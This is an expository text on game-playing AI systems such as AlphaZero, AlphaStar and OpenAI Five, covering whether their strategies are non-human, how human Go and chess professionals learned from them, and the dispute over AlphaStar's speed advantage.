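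After watching a few games, Mok Jin-seok, who directed South Korea's national Go team, said that AlphaGo Zero seemed to play more like a human than its predecessors did, although they had learned from human games and it had not. This goes against the simple version of the theory, in which learning without human games makes play less human. Like most of the remarks describing machine play as alien, his was an early impression based on a small sample.

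### AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero applies a more general form of AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Game Changer* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan describe AlphaZero's distinctive chess style, based mainly on its games against the conventional program Stockfish. AlphaZero often advances the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king, gives up material for a lasting initiative, and restricts the opponent's pieces for long stretches.

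Each of these ideas had human precedents, and the former world champion Garry Kasparov said that AlphaZero's dynamic style was much like his own. Much of the surprise came from the contrast with other chess programs, which had a reputation for holding on to material. Sadler and Regan were also choosing games for a book, so they had reason to prefer striking games to quiet draws.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) made a more systematic comparison in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They saved copies of the network throughout a million training steps and compared its opening choices with those in human games going back to 1475. They had only 135 games from before 1800, but about 10,000 per decade for the twentieth century.

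Before training, AlphaZero spread its probability evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, then narrowed its choice as it trained, whereas people began with an overwhelming preference for 1. e4, the advance of the king's pawn by two squares, and gradually took up alternatives. McGrath and colleagues measure the spread of first moves with *entropy*, which is expressed in bits and grows as choices become more evenly spread. Raising 2 to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally popular moves.

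| Player | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training (three runs) | 2.76 to 3.02 bits | 7 to 8 |
| People, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

The directions of change are more meaningful than the final levels because AlphaZero learned from games with added randomness, so its network kept some probability on every move, including poor ones.

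Although it took a different route, the network arrived at familiar openings. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, it quickly adopted 1. e4 and 1. d4, the standard advances of the two central pawns. The combined probability it gave to four well-known replies to 1. e4 rose from 20%, the level expected by chance, to 80%. It also briefly favoured 2. d4 after 1. e4 e5, then switched to 2. Nf3, the usual human choice.

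In the Ruy Lopez opening (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5), Black's traditional reply is 3...a6. Players long considered the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, slightly worse, until the world champion Vladimir Kramnik made it fashionable. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random starting point, and the runs came to favour two different replies. In some runs, AlphaZero developed a preference for the Berlin soon after it had mastered the basics.

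| Training run | Berlin defence (3...Nf6) | Traditional reply (3...a6) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| B | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| C | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| D | 7.7% | 85.8% |

The two defences differ little in theory, so the result fits the prediction that equally good players can settle on different habits. Anyone who had seen only run B might have concluded that learning without human games leads to the Berlin. DeepMind's famous programs each played their public games after only one or a few training runs, so some of their apparent preferences could also be chance results of those runs.

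McGrath and colleagues also looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They took positions from human games and calculated the value of each concept, such as king safety or whether Black's queen can be captured. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts this value from the activity of one layer of the network. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, the probe scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once training had reached 64,000 steps. Probes also became able to predict many other concepts as the network trained, and a second training run gave similar results.

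Other concepts were harder to find, especially those involving pawns. Late in training, predictions of Stockfish's assessment of material from the deeper layers also became less accurate, which is consistent with earlier observations that AlphaZero values material differently. The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation came from positions where a capture was available. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation formula doesn't have to account for such exchanges because Stockfish resolves them by searching further.

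A probe can succeed because the network represents something that merely correlates with the concept. Even if the network does represent the concept, that representation may not affect its choice of move. And since McGrath and colleagues chose the concepts from human chess, the probes could not reveal a concept that people lack. Finding such concepts requires other methods, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that human games do not contain.

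The program also learned in a partly human order. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluations from simple piece counts, the piece values approached those in beginners' books after 128,000 training steps. Material became important first, followed by king safety, threats and piece mobility. Before seeing these measurements, Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, studied samples of 100 games between successive versions of the program and described a similar progression. The 16,000-step version misjudged exchanges and lost material to the 32,000-step version. The 64,000-step version beat its predecessor with attacks and long-term sacrifices, and the 128,000-step version could often accept such sacrifices, defend and win.

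Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had different versions of the program play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, it gained 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the quiet ones. The difference is in the direction Kramnik expected, but small.

### Search during play

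The three DeepMind programs owed much of their strength to *Monte Carlo tree search*. Before each move, the program runs many simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then usually plays the move it has examined most often.

Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds in Go. With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Its network without search, playing the most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that defeated the European champion in 2015. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the complete program.

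Search also affects which strange moves the program can find. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers: its average evaluation so far and a bonus for exploration. In AlphaGo Zero, the bonus is

c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is the number that tried this move and c is a constant. The rule in the 2015 version of AlphaGo was almost identical.

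Suppose a familiar move has a probability of 0.3, a strange one has a probability of 0.0001, and their evaluations look equal. After 10,000 simulations, √N is 100. If the program has tried the familiar move 3,000 times and the strange one never, both have a bonus of about 0.01c. The strange move therefore gets its first trial at about this point, and the program can choose it if the resulting positions look good enough. A program that ran only a few hundred simulations would probably never try it. If AlphaGo's search used a probability close to the one that Silver gave for move 37, the move depended heavily on computing power during the game, as well as on the self-play training that taught the network to evaluate the result.

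AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also use search during training. The network learns to predict the moves that search selects, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. One can still check whether a surprising preference remains when search is switched off. The opening preferences reported by McGrath and colleagues do remain, since their percentages come from the network alone, but that network had learned from games in which 800 simulations preceded every move. TD-Gammon 1.0 is a simpler case because it compared only the positions immediately after each legal move, so its choices came from the trained network and the features that Tesauro had given it.

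## Studies of human players who learned from machine play

If people play better after adopting a program's unfamiliar moves, those moves are probably good. Adoption alone is weak evidence, because players also follow authority. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example from 1996, when the celebrated professional Go Seigen criticised a reply that had become popular in one opening. Professionals soon stopped playing it, even though it had a respectable win rate. Researchers therefore need to measure how good the copied moves are, as well as how popular.

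### Better moves in professional Go

Shin and colleagues scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, the self-play program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The score is

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move),

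with both rates in percent. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the professional's 49%, the professional scores 97. To follow quality over time, Shin and colleagues took each player's median score for each year and adjusted for lasting differences between players. Quality improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then rose sharply.

Human play also became more novel. The first move that makes a game's sequence of moves different from every earlier recorded game normally comes later as more games are recorded, but it came markedly earlier after strong programs appeared.

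To see whether the two changes were connected, Shin and colleagues compared the quality of these novel moves with all other moves, adjusting for the player and the move number. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, relative to the other moves played before AI.

| Kind of move | Before strong programs | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
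| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Professionals' novel moves used to lower their winning chances by about 0.6 points more than their other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 points. Novel moves improved nearly twice as much as other moves, but because only one move in 60 was novel, they directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. These results are consistent with the idea that programs encouraged people to experiment more successfully. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI increased novelty and thereby improved decisions.

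### Memorised moves and new ones

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved simply by memorising what a program plays. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game has reached a position with no precedent by then. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line improved too, even though a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

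The rise in novelty passed similar tests. Novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice also began to come earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from simulated machine games to the record and dated them just before strong programs arrived, so that a human copy of one of those sequences would no longer count as new. This hardly changed the trend in novelty.

These tests make it unlikely that memorising whole games explains everything, but they are weaker evidence against memorised fragments. A player can reach an unprecedented full-board position and still play a memorised sequence in one corner. A player may also have memorised a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, since it could be KataGo's second choice or another program's first.

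In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) took professional Go games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the corner where fighting began. The pattern that became most popular after AI arrived had made up almost 0% of play before the Go program Leela came out in February 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%. Most of the earlier favourites rapidly disappeared.

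Play also became more uniform. The four most common patterns together made up 8 to 13% of play in the years before Leela and as much as 37% afterward. Choi and colleagues also summed the squares of all the patterns' shares, which gives the chance that two randomly chosen corners follow the same pattern. That chance rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

Novelty can rise while diversity falls, because novelty is measured against past games and diversity across current ones. If every professional Go player replaces an old corner sequence with the same new one, their games will depart from previously recorded games at an earlier move and resemble each other more. A game can also be novel when every corner follows a standard sequence, if that combination of corners has not been played before.

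The strongest professionals converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the corners begun by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% of those begun by players in the bottom tenth. The players best able to judge the patterns were therefore the most willing to copy them, which is some evidence that the patterns had merit. Professionals also spent less time on these sequences during games and more on the later stages, where preparation helps less.

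Professionals may have changed how they play beyond the opening as well. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) covers professional games from 1980 to 2026. It uses KataGo's forecasts of who will own each point on the board and measures how strongly the forecasts for different areas vary together. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained positions in which distant areas depend more on each other, as in games between strong programs. This is harder to memorize than a corner sequence, although copying an opening might be enough to produce such positions.

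Much of this research uses KataGo to evaluate moves, which is somewhat circular because a player who copies one program will tend to score well with a similar one. KataGo is much stronger than any professional, so its evaluations are still good evidence about which move is best for a player who can follow it up, but people may not be able to. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that a chess program's evaluation often has limited practical value for a person, who must find a precise series of further moves to realise the advantage.

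### The missing comparison group

Historical records can't show how professionals would have played without strong programs. Choi and colleagues had no comparison group and relied on the long stability of corner play before 2017. A sudden change after decades of stability suggests that the programs influenced play, but other changes in the same year could also explain it.

A separate study by Shin's group, described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), is a natural experiment that comes closer to a controlled comparison. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new open-source programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The control is only partial because army service could have affected the players' training in other ways.

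A laboratory experiment can assign people at random. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports one with 30 groups, each with five successive generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three of the first-generation players were machines, and the other 15 groups contained only people. Later generations had no machines, so any machine strategy still in use at the end must have passed from person to person. The experiment used a laboratory task, but it tests the same mechanism as the Go studies. The paper argues that people keep a machine's discovery if it has a recognisable advantage and is not too hard to pass on.

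In chess, Bilalić and colleagues found that the arrival of neural-network programs in the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. They compared 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of a recent version of Stockfish. The moves came from games of the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. The quality of play mostly rose steadily over the four decades.

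The study's design may be part of the reason. Bilalić and colleagues excluded the first ten moves of each game, where players are most likely to use prepared ideas, and their data end soon after the most widely used chess program adopted a neural network. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) dates that change to Stockfish 12 in September 2020. Until then, players sometimes doubted how programs evaluated closed or strategic positions. A player can also change style without becoming measurably more accurate. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him a very different player.

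The contrast with Go has another possible explanation. Chess programs had matched the best human players by about 2006, so chess professionals had been learning from very strong programs for years before AlphaZero. Go professionals had no such program until 2016 or 2017. They may therefore have improved because they could now study any program much stronger than they were, rather than because strategies found without human games are especially valuable.

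The historical studies are good evidence that people learned from machines, but poor evidence about how much of what they learned depended on machines trained from scratch. The AlphaGo that beat Lee had learned from human games, and professionals could begin studying with Leela months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Later programs learned in various ways, and the game records do not show which program a player had studied. In chess, Stockfish 12 added a neural network to a program that had long used human-designed evaluation.

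### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied only AlphaZero, which trained without human games. They searched its network for chess ideas that people might not know and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

In any position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Schut and colleagues define a *concept* as a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that it rejected, and looked for weights that gave higher scores throughout the preferred line than in the rejected ones. Suppose a layer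 had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would separate the lines, with scores of 5 and 3. Real layers have thousands of activations, so many sets of weights would work, and the method favours those with few non-zero entries. It can also find concepts that the preferred line avoids, by requiring lower scores there instead.

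The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero learned the ideas that distinguish these versions after it had learned the basics.

Schut and colleagues next discarded concepts that were not teachable. For each candidate, they collected example positions and chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to copy the final version's choices on some examples and tested it on others. Students trained on examples of a concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

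To test whether a concept was novel, Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than an equal number of directions from the human games, no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

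A concept that passes the filter is "absent from human games" only in a limited sense. The network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it may represent them in finer detail for reasons unrelated to new ideas. Passing also doesn't show that no person ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts often combine familiar elements, and say the novelty lies in where and how AlphaZero combines them.

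In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn move has weakened Black's king. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. The grandmaster missed this use of two old ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen.

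The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
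| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the spread in their own counts implies about 0.3. With the larger error, the 95% range for the average gain is roughly 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, which still excludes zero. Even this range treats the concepts as independent, although each grandmaster contributed results for three or four of them.

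The larger weakness is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, as some of the student networks did. The players might have improved because they learned to expect counterintuitive answers in general, or because the later puzzles were easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. They consider the first explanation less likely for players who routinely look for hidden ideas, and describe the study as a proof of concept. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", so these moves were at least unfamiliar to top players. Whether learning them helps players win more games remains untested.

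### Strategies that stop being non-human

Human Go players' moves were already becoming more like those of machines before anyone could copy them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a study that replayed 300 years of human Go games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program chose the human player's move more often in more recent games. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became public.

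Beheim compared the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and the main families of openings were still those of the late twentieth century. He concludes that AI has had a modest effect on openings compared with the wave of experiments in the 1930s. His measure compares each year with the one before, so it drops once players settle into new habits, even if they never return to the old ones. The first two moves are also too few to show the corner patterns that Choi and colleagues studied.

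Beheim thinks AlphaGo's play was not necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016, but would have been in 1916, and would have seemed totally alien to players of the feudal era. Whether a program plays unlike people therefore depends on which period's players it is compared with. The corner pattern that rose from almost 0% to 18.7% was a non-human strategy by the standard of professional games up to 2016, but a few years later it was the most common human choice.

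The date of the games also matters when a program trains on human play. A program that learns to imitate professional Go games from 2021 will pick up patterns that the players learned from machines. If a program that learned from scratch plays the same way, that is weak evidence that people and machines reach the same ideas independently.

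## Records of machine play in StarCraft II and Dota 2

A chess player can copy one of AlphaZero's sacrifices by making the same moves, but a plan in StarCraft II or Dota 2 must also be carried out quickly and accurately, so the same plan can win for one player and lose for another. A program that wins with an unfamiliar plan may have found a good idea that people missed, or it may be making a mediocre idea work through better control.

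Differences in training complicate the evidence from the two best-known video-game programs. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II from human games before it began reinforcement learning, while OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 from scratch.

### StarCraft II and AlphaStar's public games

StarCraft II is a war game, usually between two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources. Players can spend these resources on more workers, which increases their income later, or on technology and an army. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game. Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout their opponent. They act simultaneously rather than in turns, and may have to fight in one place while building in another. AlphaStar chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. This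 gives it about 10^26 possible actions at each step, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues.

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, and a week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind kept the results secret until January, when it published them in *AlphaStar* (2019). All ten games used the same map, and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, each with its own units. Komincz was among the ten strongest Protoss players, but Wünsch normally played another race, Zerg.

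The two professionals faced a different agent in every game. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, explains that each agent had an incentive during training to use its own set of units. Some of the variety the professionals faced was therefore by design.

In 2019, a later version of AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's official online ladder against people who had agreed to take part but didn't know when they were facing it. It earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

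Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on Wünsch's 200 most recent games, which gave him a rating of 6,334. In their model, a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar would therefore have had about a 46% chance of beating Wünsch as Protoss and a 19% chance as Zerg. These estimates are rough, since the final version played only 30 games with each race, but they suggest that the ladder version, which had to handle all three races under tighter limits, was much closer to professional level than the ten straight wins implied.

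Every AlphaStar agent that played in public was first trained on human replays, and DeepMind also trained the ladder version with a KL penalty for departing from human play. AlphaStar's unusual strategies, like AlphaGo's move 37, therefore can't show what a program finds without human examples.

### What professionals found strange and familiar

After his defeat, Wünsch said that AlphaStar turned well-known strategies on their head and used some he "hadn't thought of before". MaNa, by contrast, was surprised to see "a very human style of gameplay".

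DeepMind reports that agents favoured quick, risky attacks early in training, which later agents learned to beat. Later agents also built more workers than usual at a base to strengthen their economy, and sacrificed two Oracles, flying units that are good at killing workers, to disrupt the opponent's economy. DeepMind compares this progression to how human players have learned to beat each other's favourite strategies since the game came out.

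Players used stronger language about the ladder version. In DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer calls its play "unimaginably unusual" and wonders how much of the game people have really explored. Wünsch praises its judgment of when to fight and when to withdraw, which people also admire in strong human players. MaNa thought it had developed its own strategies but still saw weaknesses in its play.

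All three had advised DeepMind, and DeepMind chose which remarks to publish. Other players were less impressed. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then the United Kingdom's top player, thought AlphaStar often made inefficient strategic decisions, and Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha noted that it lost one game to an unorthodox army of only flying units.

Korzekwa looked at ladder replays that players had shared because they suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. The suspected agents never used *control groups*, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players use to select units. They sometimes trapped themselves in their own base with badly placed buildings, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck, or persisted with a failing plan. In one lost position, an agent dropped workers from the air into the enemy base to fight.

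Most of these habits hurt AlphaStar. It did not use control groups simply because it can select units directly and does not need keyboard shortcuts. The sample also favours strange behaviour, because players identified the agents partly by how oddly they played.

AlphaStar's training opponents may explain other habits. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals attributed its wall-building to RL, especially to *exploiters*, agents that DeepMind trained to find weaknesses in the other agents. If a wall had a gap, an exploiter was likely to sneak through it. A player who rarely meets such opponents may have less reason to build perfect walls.

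### Changes in AlphaStar's armies

Vinyals and colleagues also counted the units that their Protoss agents built over 44 days of training. The *main agents*, which trained to beat every kind of opponent and later played on the ladder, changed their mix of units gradually, while the exploiters switched rapidly from one mix to another.

This difference partly reflects how DeepMind trained them. It regularly reset exploiters to the parameters learned from human games so they could specialise in something else, but it never reset the main agents. An exploiter could also succeed with a strategy that was poor against most opponents. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

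These counts compare AlphaStar's agents with each other over time, so an army that was new to the league could have been familiar to people for years. Before RL began, the agent that imitated human games could already build every unit in the game. Any originality in the final agents' armies therefore lay in the numbers, combinations and timing of familiar units. To measure it, researchers would need to compare those armies with a large set of human games from the same period, much as Shin and colleagues did for opening moves in Go.

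### How control can rescue a poor plan

Better control alone can decide a battle between equal armies. For example, two players might each have two identical units that fire once per second and die after four hits. The first player aims both units at the same enemy, while the second player's units each shoot at a different one. After two seconds, the first player has destroyed one enemy and still has both units, each of which has taken two hits. After two more seconds, the other enemy is dead too, and the first player has at least one unit left, even if the last enemy aimed all its remaining shots at the same target.

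In the December games, AlphaStar relied heavily on Stalkers, walking units that can learn to teleport a short distance. Stalkers normally do badly against Immortals, which are slower and more powerful, but a player who teleports each damaged Stalker to safety at the right moment may win anyway. Human experts could be right to advise people against such an army, even though it works for a program.

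People could more plausibly copy the extra workers, because ordering another worker doesn't take fast or precise control. The larger economy could still help AlphaStar more than it would help a person, if AlphaStar's skill in battle let it survive with a smaller army in the meantime. DeepMind's announcement does not include a test of whether the extra workers help without that skill.

### The dispute over speed and vision

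Players usually measure speed in *actions per minute* (APM). DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in the December games, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for Wünsch, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, it added that Wünsch's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys and other shortcuts, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

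Korzekwa looked at what the players did in their fastest five seconds. In the second game between AlphaStar and MaNa, MaNa peaked at 615 APM and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by flicking between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won the game, while moving units individually, picking out vulnerable targets and using special abilities.

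For comparison, Korzekwa studied 15 games between professionals. Their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 actions per minute. After excluding repeated commands and orders to the base, he could not confidently identify any peak above 450. AlphaStar's five-second peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he isn't an expert player and had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat.

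Professionals can exceed 600 actions per minute when they repeat a familiar command, but they can't choose a new, precise target for every action at that rate. AlphaStar's advantage in battle therefore included fast decisions as well as fast execution. Deciding quickly is a real skill, but it doesn't give people a new strategy to learn.

The December agents also received information about every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a person has to move the game's camera to see different areas in detail. DeepMind later trained a version that had to use the camera. In internal tests, it was almost as strong as a new agent without this restriction, but MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game by repeatedly harassing it until it mishandled its units. Korzekwa considers three explanations: the camera made the game harder, the agent had trained for only a week, or the earlier agents had the same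 weakness and MaNa had not yet found it. One game is not enough evidence to choose between them.

Canaan (2019) doubts that any game can offer a completely fair comparison between programs and people, because a program would have to be very similar to a human physically, mentally and socially. Strategies can be judged without such close similarity. If an unusual plan still works when the program is limited to human speed, superhuman control is less likely to explain its success.

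### AlphaStar at closer to human speed

For the ladder games, DeepMind required AlphaStar to use the camera and limited it to 22 actions, including camera movements, in any five seconds. The program waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations of the game, and processing and network delays added about 110 milliseconds before it acted.

Vinyals and colleagues report the number of actions per minute (APM) that each player exceeded only 0.1% of the time. It ranged from 537 to 823 for AlphaStar, depending on the race, and from 789 to 1,663 for people. Human totals include many wasted repetitions, as Rock Paper Shotgun points out, so lower totals alone don't prove that AlphaStar was slower in battle. But in the suspected AlphaStar replays that Korzekwa checked, APM peaked at no more than 380, and those peaks occurred outside combat.

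Wünsch thought the limited version felt very different from the one in the original matches. He said its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that a person could theoretically match it. He noticed that it could miss things when he attacked in several places at once. He wasn't an independent judge, because he had helped DeepMind choose the restrictions and is a co-author of the paper, but he had played against the unrestricted version and lost.

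AlphaStar kept some advantages over human players, such as being able to select any combination of its units and to choose targets outside the camera view more accurately. Vinyals and colleagues think it made little use of these abilities because it had learned from human games. DeepMind gives a similar explanation for AlphaStar's low average APM in December. If they are right, the human replays made both AlphaStar's strategies and its handling of units more human. They did not test this by comparing the program with one that had learned from scratch.

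The professionals' October comments suggest that AlphaStar's style remained unusual under the new limits. Schwimer described it as about as fast as the best professionals but still thought its strategies were its own, so superhuman speed probably doesn't explain everything players found strange. His remarks are too general to show which strategies were new or whether they helped it win.

### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

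Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a *hero* with special abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. Computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march along three routes, or *lanes*, towards each base. Heroes gain gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and become stronger by buying items and improving their abilities. As in StarCraft II, each team sees only part of the map.

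*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a ten-month run in which OpenAI trained one policy by self-play. A copy of the policy controlled each of the five heroes. The policy played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest.

The program used no human demonstrations, but people still contributed a good deal of strategy:

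- The reward included gold, kills, deaths and similar measures that players use to judge their progress. OpenAI staff chose these from their own knowledge of the game.
- Handwritten code decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. It also controlled the courier, a unit that delivers items.
- The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its games excluded items that let a player control several units at once.
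- In an early version, OpenAI assigned heroes to random lanes at the start of training games and penalised them for leaving, so that they would try different arrangements.

OpenAI Five therefore couldn't discover new orders for buying items, or strategies that depended on the other 100 heroes. But the shaped reward did not have to specify every useful technique. OpenAI's earlier bot for one-against-one games received a special reward for *creep blocking*, walking in front of friendly creeps to slow them down. A later model for two-against-two games learned the technique without that reward, after a researcher left it training during his holiday.

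OpenAI also trained a one-against-one bot whose reward depended only on winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached semi-professional level, below OpenAI's best bot. The detailed reward therefore helped a lot but was not essential in this simpler version of the game. OpenAI did not report whether the two bots had different styles.

### OpenAI Five's results

OpenAI Five lost two games against professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

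That percentage includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before the main game had begun. Without those games, the program won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. OpenAI held the event partly to find out whether people could exploit the program or beat it reliably. Twenty-nine teams won at least one game. But the average team played only two or three games, so most had little chance to study how the program played.

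### Which of its habits were new

According to OpenAI's June 2018 account, the program's heroes wandered aimlessly at first. After several hours of training, they collected gold in lanes and fought over the middle of the map. After several days, the program consistently used basic human strategies, such as moving heroes between lanes to gain an advantage. Later, it became good at advancing with all five heroes together, also a known human strategy.

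OpenAI Five often gave up its own *safe lane*, where its heroes could normally gather gold with less risk, to take control of the enemy's safe lane. The tactic looked odd, but it was already standard among professionals, who had adopted it only in the previous few years. Blitz, a professional commentator, said he had learned it after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. OpenAI Five learned the tactic without human games, although the random lane assignments had made it try unusual arrangements.

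OpenAI Five differed more clearly from human teams in how it shared resources. Human teams usually let certain heroes collect most of the gold, while *support* heroes help them and take less. OpenAI Five gave its supports a lot of gold and experience early on. According to OpenAI, this let the team reach its maximum damage sooner, win fights and finish the game quickly.

The reward may also have encouraged this habit. Early in training, each hero earned reward mainly for its own progress, so even supports had a reason to collect gold. OpenAI gradually changed the reward until every hero received the team's average. Gold then counted equally whoever held it, so the reward did not directly favour reserving it for certain heroes, as human players do.

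OpenAI Five also moved on from the early stage of the game sooner than its opponents, by ambushing enemy heroes and attacking towers as a group. Its training may again be part of the reason. That training, unlike AlphaStar's, discounted future rewards, eventually with a half-life of five minutes. At that rate, a reward 45 minutes away counts for about one five-hundredth as much as an immediate one. The discount favours quick gains more than the game's rules do, since a win is worth the same whenever it comes.

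Fast reactions may also have helped. OpenAI Five averaged only 150 to 170 APM, but it reacted in about 80 milliseconds, faster than people can, and received all the available information at once. But Blitz judged it only about average at *last-hitting*, or striking the final blow on a creep to collect its gold. It still won two of its first three games against each of two strong teams, one of them semi-professional, so it did not need to be better than people at every mechanical skill.

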